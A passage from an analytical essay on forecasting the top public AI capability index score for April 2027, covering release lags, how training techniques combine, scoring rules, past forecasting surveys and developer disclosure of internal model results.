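Individual models also land above or below any trend. Past record-setters were less than a point from Epoch AI's line on average, but scores near the top of the scale are less reliable, and nobody knows exactly when the next releases will come. Spreading each of the nine results out with a normal error that has a standard deviation of 2 points, and not letting the record fall below 174, gives this distribution:

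| Highest public ECI score on April 1, 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Still 174 | 8% |
| 174 to 177 | 21% |
| 177 to 180 | 30% |
| 180 to 183 | 26% |
| 183 to 186 | 11% |
| Above 186 | 4% |

The forecast has a mean of 179.3 and a median of 179.1, close to the simple estimate of 179.5, because the adjustments nearly cancel out. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 174.4 to 183.9, which is more than eight months of progress at the trend rate. Publishing only the mean would hide that range.

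The 8% chance of no new record comes almost entirely from the longer lag. It seems about right, because the longest gap between records from September 2024 to June 2026 was 104 days, and having no new record would require a gap of more than 143 days. The top of the distribution may be a little too high because the calculation treats pace and lag as independent. A company whose models improve very fast will also reach dangerous abilities sooner and may hold those models back for longer.

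### Counting a new technique once

Suppose that in December a developer announces a technique that adds 4 points to a model when used alone. Adding all 4 points to the forecast could overstate the gain.

There is perhaps a 50% chance that the best hidden model already uses the technique, in which case any estimate of that model's score includes the gain. Otherwise, suppose the technique keeps two thirds of its value when combined with the developer's other improvements, as one of Goodman's techniques did. The expected addition to the hidden model's score is

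0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (2/3 × 4) = 1.3 points.

The technique will actually add either nothing or 2.7 points, so it also widens the distribution slightly.

The 1.3 points should be added to a forecast that starts from the hidden model and adds improvements one by one, but mostly left out of a forecast based on the public trend, because gains from similar techniques already make up much of that trend. If new techniques supply 10 of the 14 points a year, a trend forecast already includes 3.9 points from them by April 1, even though the forecaster doesn't know what they will be. The announced technique is one of these expected gains, so it should raise the trend forecast only if it suggests that the total gain from new techniques will be larger than usual.

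If three quarters of the technique's value replaces gains that the forecaster expected anyway, 0.3 points remain. Even 0.3 may be too much for the April forecast, because a new pretraining method requires a new pretraining run. Outsiders think that run takes three or four months for the largest models, and further training and safety testing follow it. A method that a developer first used in December would probably not be ready by April.

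### Which assumptions matter most

The central case of 178.3 starts from 174 and assumes a pace of 14 points a year and no change in the lag. Each row of the next table changes one assumption in this case.

| Change | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Start from the old trend line instead of 174 | −6.1 |
| Double the pace to 28 points a year | +4.3 |
| Lengthen the lag by three months | −3.5 |
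| Shorten the lag by two months | +2.3 |
| Add the invented technique to the trend | +0.3 |

The choice of starting point has the largest effect, though in practice a lower start would just leave the record at 174. Of the inputs that can still change, the lag matters more than the pace over these five months, and forecasts using the shortest and longest lags differ by 5.8 points. The pace becomes more important in longer forecasts. Doubling it would add 18 points to a forecast for April 2028, while the effect of the lag at 14 points a year would stay the same.

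The best model in existence on April 1, public or not, needs a separate forecast. Anthropic's internal model was already at about 180 in November. Adding 143 days of progress at 14 points a year gives about 185, and twice that pace gives 191. A longer release lag lowers the public record but not this estimate, which includes unreleased models. The invented technique also matters more here, because it only has to be in a finished internal model by April, not a released product. This forecast may never be scored, because Epoch AI can't test a hidden model. Someone would have to wait for the developer to publish a result and then convert it from another scale.

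### Asking about the release date and the score separately

The record is fairly easy to forecast and check because unreleased models don't count. Questions about a named model are harder because the answer also depends on whether the model is released. Suppose the question is "Will OpenAI release GPT-7 by April 1 with an ECI score above 178?" A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of release by then, and a 70% chance of such a score if it is released, should answer 42%. If the answer is no, the model could have been weak or OpenAI could still have been testing it, so the forecaster learns little about which estimate was wrong.

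The organizer can separate release timing from performance by asking two questions. The first is when the developer will release the model, with "not by the end of 2027" as a possible answer, and the second is what the model will score if it is released by then. If the developer doesn't release it by then, the organizer cancels the score question and grades only the date forecast. Giving the model a score of zero or using a rumored internal result would mix up timing and performance again.

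If a developer releases a weakened version of a model, a forecasting question needs a rule for which version counts. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2, the version with extra safeguards, to everyone, but organizations must apply for Mythos 5.2. A question about public models should use Fable's score, even if Mythos scores higher. Question writers should also specify whether they mean the standard product or the best variant sold under that name, since variants of GPT-5.5 scored up to 18 points apart.

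Test settings can make an even larger difference. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with the standard test software at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured both scores, and OpenAI highlighted the higher one. A question about just "the score on ARC-AGI-3" would have had two defensible answers 37 points apart, so the wording should name the tester, the test software, the reasoning effort and the tools the model may use.

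Even two general indexes can rank the same models differently. GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it at 61 points, tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. A forecaster who was right about the ECI could therefore be badly wrong about Artificial Analysis' index.

### When the index changes under the forecast

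Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI in November. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) explains that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch can now estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about a point on average, but that is enough to decide a close question, such as which of these two models ranks first. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported them tied for first place in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

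Perfect benchmark scores cause a related problem. An S-curve reaches 100% only at infinite ability, so anyone fitting one has to replace a perfect score with something slightly lower. If the curve has a slope of 1, treating 100% as 99.9% instead of 99% puts the model 2.3 units further above the benchmark's difficulty. Tim H points out that Epoch's new index depends on this choice (*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, 2026). The choice will matter more as scores like Astra's 100% on ExploitBench (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*) become common.

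The prediction market Manifold has a question on the highest ECI score of 2026, which will be resolved using whatever official scores Epoch reports at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores changes, whoever resolves the question may adjust them. This is flexible, but traders have to guess whether and how that person would adjust the scores.

A better question is how far the best public model will be ahead of Fable 5.2, with both scores taken from the same published table. If a refit raises every score by two points, the lead stays the same. For this question, the median forecast above becomes a lead of 5.1 points. A refit that stretches the scale would still distort the lead, so the organizer should save the table on the day the question opens and check whether the gaps between older models' scores have changed. The final table should come from a fixed date about a month after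 April 1, to give Epoch time to test late releases.

### A scoring rule that rewards honest uncertainty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Counting how often a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the result is not proper, because a forecaster could get a perfect score by giving very wide intervals.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is proper and suits both questions. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is at most x, and y is the actual result, then

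CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

The term 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. For index scores, the CRPS is in points. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute difference between that number and the result.

| Record on April 1 | CRPS of the distribution above | CRPS of a single forecast of 179.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 174 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
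| 179 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 185 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The single number scores slightly better when it is nearly right and clearly worse when it misses. The logarithmic score, which depends on the probability a forecaster gave to the actual result, is also proper, but it gives no credit for probability placed on nearby values. If the result is 181, a forecaster who put most of the probability on 177 to 180 should score better than one who put most of it on 186 or more, and the CRPS ensures this.

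### How well people have forecast model scores

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes the largest published test of such forecasts, an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores that models would reach by the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised three of the starting scores.

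| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

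Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for Cybench was far off. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so they misjudged what companies would publish as well as how capable the models would be. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. But the intervals are not independent tests, because a surprising result on one benchmark makes many forecasters miss at once.

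Forecasters also reacted too strongly to a single new model. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 and about 10% above it afterward. OpenAI reported a score of 24% for o3, but the model scored no higher than 18.7% in Epoch's own tests. This is a reason not to extrapolate all of Fable 5.2's jump.

The statistical method of Pimpale and colleagues made nearly the same errors as the survey respondents. It predicted 87% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the survey median was 88%, and 66% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the median was 62%. Both forecasts were too high on coding and too low on hacking, so averaging them would not have helped.

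AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to take a new survey, which closed in January. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her 2026 predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She judged that her benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high. She forecast that the top ECI score at the end of 2026 would be 169, and Fable 5.2 exceeded that by five points seven weeks before the end of the year.

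The date of a forecast can matter as much as who made it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for people with outstanding forecasting records and 3 for the public. The longest task length measured at that success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. METR added Mythos Preview to its results on May 8, before the survey closed, so people who answered after that date had information that the others lacked. Grading the two groups together would be unfair.

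In April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* put the chance of a record of at least 170 at 73%. Epoch AI's straight-line trend, fitted later and to more models, gives 169.9 for December 31. The traders' most likely range was 170 to 175. Fable 5.2's score falls within that range, and still would without the two or three points of drift in the index.

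## Experiments and disclosures that would settle the open questions

The forecast for April 2027 relied on guesses about how much of a technique's gain remains when a developer combines it with others, and about how long developers hold models before releasing them. It would cost a frontier developer little to measure how techniques combine. Outsiders can learn about the release delay only from what developers disclose.

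### Training every combination

To find out how *k* techniques combine, a researcher can run a full factorial experiment, training a model with every possible combination of them, including none. This takes 2^*k* models. Five techniques require 32 models, or 96 at three model sizes. Each model needs its own tuning, and if that takes ten attempts per model, the experiment needs 960 training runs. The researcher should measure task scores as well as loss.

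A factorial experiment measures interactions more precisely than a separate four-model test of each pair. If scores from repeated runs of the same recipe vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, an interaction calculated from four models has a standard error of 2 points, so noise could easily hide a real interaction of that size. With all 32 models, the researcher compares four groups of eight instead of four single models, and the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

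The researcher can halve the cost by training only the 16 models with an odd number of techniques: each technique alone, every set of three, and all five together. These are enough to estimate the five separate gains and the ten interactions between pairs, provided that groups of three or more techniques don't interact. This condition is needed because an interaction between A and B would look the same in these models as a three-way interaction among C, D and E. The researcher would also have to repeat some runs to estimate the random error.

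Eight models, a quarter of the full number, are too few. Whichever eight the researcher picks, the separate gain of at least one technique can't be distinguished from an interaction between two others, and the experiment is meant to measure those interactions.

If each model size takes ten times as much compute as the one below, the largest of the three uses 90% of the total compute. A sensible compromise is to train all 32 combinations at the two smaller sizes and only 16 at the largest. This saves 45% of the compute, and the results from the smaller models show whether it is safe to ignore three-way interactions.

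Even the full version would take little compute by a frontier developer's standards. With 10²¹ operations for each of the largest runs and ten tuning attempts per model, it would take about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. That is about 0.4% of the compute for a single frontier training run, if such a run takes 10²⁶ operations.

Patel and Han have run a small public experiment of this kind. They took open model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. At that budget, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes 3.7 times. They concluded that the two gains are mostly independent, because a statistical model that adds them explains 88% of the variance in benchmark scores.

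An additive model explained 88% of the variance in Patel and Han's results, but this is weaker evidence of additivity than it seems. Suppose two techniques add 10 points each when used alone but only 13 together. They overlap heavily, yet an additive model explains 87% of the variance among the four scores. If they add 42 points together, they are strong complements, and the model explains 88%. Patel and Han had a larger grid and noisy benchmarks, so some of their unexplained 12% is random error and the true interaction may well be small. The size of the interaction, with a margin of error, would be better evidence than the share of variance.

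### Adding a technique or removing it

How much a technique improves a model depends on which techniques the model already uses. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 40% with neither technique, 48% with A, 50% with B and 54% with both.

| Order of adding the techniques | Points from A | Points from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| B first | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Average | 6 | 8 | 14 |

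Adding A to the weak baseline raises the score by 8 points, but removing A from the strong model lowers the score by only 4. Adding each technique to the baseline separately and summing the gains gives 18 points, while removing each from the strong model, the method Gundlach and colleagues used, and summing the losses gives 10.

Averaging over every order gives values that always sum to the true joint gain. This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist who proposed it for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For technique A it is

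value of A = Σ [*s*! × (*k* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *k*!] × [score(S and A) − score(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other techniques, and *s* is the number of techniques in S. Five techniques have 120 possible orders, but the same 32 models are enough to calculate all of them.

The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit for past progress, but a forecaster usually needs to know how much a technique will add to a particular model. If the current model already includes B, adding A will raise its score by 4 points, rather than by A's Shapley value of 6. The average also hides the interaction between A and B, because their values would still be 6 and 8 if their gains were additive. Developers who publish ablations should therefore state which model they started from and whether they added or removed the technique.

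### What the results would mean at the frontier

The next table gives four invented sets of results. Each figure is the joint log gain as a share of the sum of the separate log gains, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

| 10¹⁹ operations | 10²⁰ operations | 10²¹ operations | Interpretation for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 101% | 99% | Roughly additive |
| 70% | 71% | 69% | Substitutes |
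| 130% | 128% | 131% | Complements |
| 70% | 85% | 100% | Open |

In the last row, the techniques look additive at the largest size tested. Extending the results in a straight line gives 175% at 10²⁶ operations, which would make the techniques strong complements, but the rise could just as well stop at 100%. The experiment would have to include larger models to distinguish between these outcomes.

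Even steady results become much less certain at the frontier, because the experiment covers a hundredfold range of compute and the forecast extends it by another factor of 100,000. The standard error of the extrapolated line at 10²⁶ operations is about 9 percentage points, more than four times the error of each measurement. The result in the second row would still indicate substitutes, but the result in the first would be consistent with a joint gain about 15% above or below the prediction. These estimates assume that any trend is a straight line.

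Some interactions probably change with scale. Patel and Han suggest that many improvements to model design were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, for example by preventing numerical failures that can ruin them. Such improvements may show no gain in a small model. Careful filtering of the training text may be less valuable in large models, which need a great deal of data and have enough capacity to learn from worse text. A factorial experiment on small models could therefore undervalue techniques that make larger runs possible and overvalue filtering.

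Settling the dispute over pretraining and reinforcement learning would take fewer models. A developer could apply the old and the new reinforcement learning separately to an old and a new base model, producing four models. Testing each with short and long reasoning would cover all eight combinations without further training. For OpenAI, the most informative additions would be o3's base model with GPT-6.2 Astra's later training, and Astra's base model with o3's later training. These would help show why Astra's AECI score rose so much less than expected from its lower loss.

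### Evidence about the hidden lead

A developer could publish the score of every internal model three months after its staff started using it. Anthropic's recent release lag was about that long, so customers would often have an equally good model by then and competitors would learn little. Outsiders would have a record of past leads, including those from models the company never sold, such as Model 2, and could check whether the lag was changing. They would still have to estimate the current lead from that record.

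The record needs a consistent starting date. METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment because it puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

Disclosures should also state which models share a base. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as public models, and inferred that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, these gaps come from differences in later training and can't be used to predict the next base model. Publishing even a few scores also lets outsiders test an evaluator's interpretation. dprkay redrew METR's trend lines and found that the scores fit a jump at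 the first Mythos model followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

Loss per character on a shared test set would make different companies' pretraining comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.76 per token and averages four characters per token, while another has 0.57 and averages three. Both have a loss of 0.19 per character, so they predict the text equally well.

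An independent organization could collect new, unpublished text, including code, mathematics and ordinary prose, and have developers run their base models on it under supervision. Developers could also run their old models on this text to recalculate their whole loss curves. If OpenAI's loss also fell abruptly in 2026 on text unrelated to its own code, the drop would probably not be an artifact of its test set. The organization would need new text for each round because developers might train on the old text. It could run an unchanged open model on each new set to check whether the text was harder. thezvi argues that developers needn't wait for comparable figures, since the change between a company's successive models matters most at first.

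Developers could also record their predictions publicly without revealing them until release. Before a training run, a company would write down the loss and scores it expects, add a long random string, and publish a cryptographic hash of the result, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the text. At release it would publish the original text, and anyone could check it against the code. The random string prevents outsiders from finding the prediction by hashing every plausible score. At least one developer, Anthropic, already makes suitable forecasts. METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lists forecasts of a future model's metrics among the data it received from the company.

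Sealed predictions could also test how techniques combine at full scale, where a factorial experiment would be far too expensive. The company would record the gain from each new technique in small models and the joint gain it expects in the large one. A single wrong prediction could have many causes, but if the joint log gain were about 20% below the sum of the separate log gains across ten releases, forecasters would have good evidence to reduce the summed gains by that much. The company would have to commit to opening every prediction, including those for models it cancels.

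### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators can examine evidence that a company won't publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa writes that METR got more access than it had expected.

METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them, so the scores on the chart are Anthropic's own. An evaluator that ran even a small, fixed set of benchmarks on each internal model could check these scores and put them on the public ECI scale, which would remove the need to convert from AECI points.

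A second problem is that evaluators can't always show the public their evidence. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing but can't evaluate it, and METR acknowledged that this makes them rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report from Anthropic, but that might not make any more of it public.

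Outside review can still catch errors. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought the report didn't give enough evidence to conclude that the risk from automated research was very low, though it agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence.

### METR's and Kaplan's proposals

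In the same review, METR recommended that Anthropic survey more staff, offer them a finer range of answers and change how it frames its questions. METR also asked for other evidence that could act as a leading indicator, which changes before the outcome of interest does. For a forecaster, the scores and losses of internal models are leading indicators because they change months before the public frontier does. Surveys are less useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their previous rate.

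After OpenAI published its losses, METR's Ajeya Cotra said she hoped other companies would do the same. Anthropic did so 12 days after OpenAI, but Kaplan does not want loss to be the only shared measure. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to track several indicators of general capability, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and other developers and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers' work.

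The measures of general capability would help forecasters most, because they include the gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't capture. The measure of research speed would help with forecasts a year or more ahead. How much outsiders benefit depends on who receives the data, since a private exchange of figures between Anthropic and OpenAI would show each company the other's hidden lead without informing the public.

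### The obstacles to disclosure

Most of these disclosures would take little extra work. Developers already calculate losses and scores for their own use, and an outside assessment takes a few people a few months. Factorial experiments require more because they take researchers' time as well as computing time, and a company whose current methods work may see no reason to test combinations it doesn't plan to use.

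Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable for training methods, because a competitor that learned which optimizer or data filter had worked could copy it, and faster progress at other companies might also make AI more dangerous. The concern is much weaker for a single index score, which shows how good a model is but not how to build it.

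Even a score has some commercial value. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hesitated to publish its losses because they give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. A company that learns it is behind may work faster or release a model earlier. Delaying publication reduces this problem, as does reporting how techniques interact without naming them. A table that gives only the gains from "A", "B" and both together would be enough for a forecaster if an outside evaluator had checked it.

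A company may also be more willing to disclose something once a competitor has. thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's losses. If so, Anthropic withheld the losses in November and published them in December, after OpenAI had gone first.

Selective disclosure is the hardest problem for a forecaster to correct. Suppose a company has four internal models that lead the public frontier by 1, 2, 3 and 10 points. The average lead is 4 points, but if the company withholds the strongest model for security reasons, outsiders will calculate an average of 2. A company seeking investors might publish only the 10-point lead. Both figures would be accurate, so checking the published scores wouldn't reveal the bias. The best protection is a rule that the company adopts before it knows the results, such as publishing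 scores for every model that most employees can use, on a fixed date and with the same benchmarks. An evaluator could then confirm that no model was missing without revealing anything else.

### What outsiders can do with open-weight models

Anyone can run and further train an open-weight model. Outsiders can also run a useful factorial experiment by training small models from public recipes. If the largest runs use 10¹⁹ operations, as Patel and Han's did, testing every combination of five techniques at three sizes, with ten tuning attempts per model, takes about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations. Eight Nvidia H100 processors, the hardware used in the NanoGPT speedrun, could finish in about two weeks if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

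Researchers can also use open base models to test how stages of training combine. They could apply the same reinforcement learning to an older and a newer base model from the same family, and test both before and after that training, with short and long answers. Repeating this with several families would show whether the interaction is consistent. Outsiders can calculate these models' loss per character on any text, so they can also measure how well loss predicts scores before and after further training. Both experiments would help forecasters interpret the few figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

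Published weights alone aren't enough to measure the effect of each technique used in the original training. Outsiders would have to train the model again without that technique, which requires the training data and a large budget. Open models also don't show which methods Anthropic and OpenAI use privately or how far ahead their unreleased models are, so a forecaster who knew exactly how all the public techniques combine could still start from the wrong baseline.
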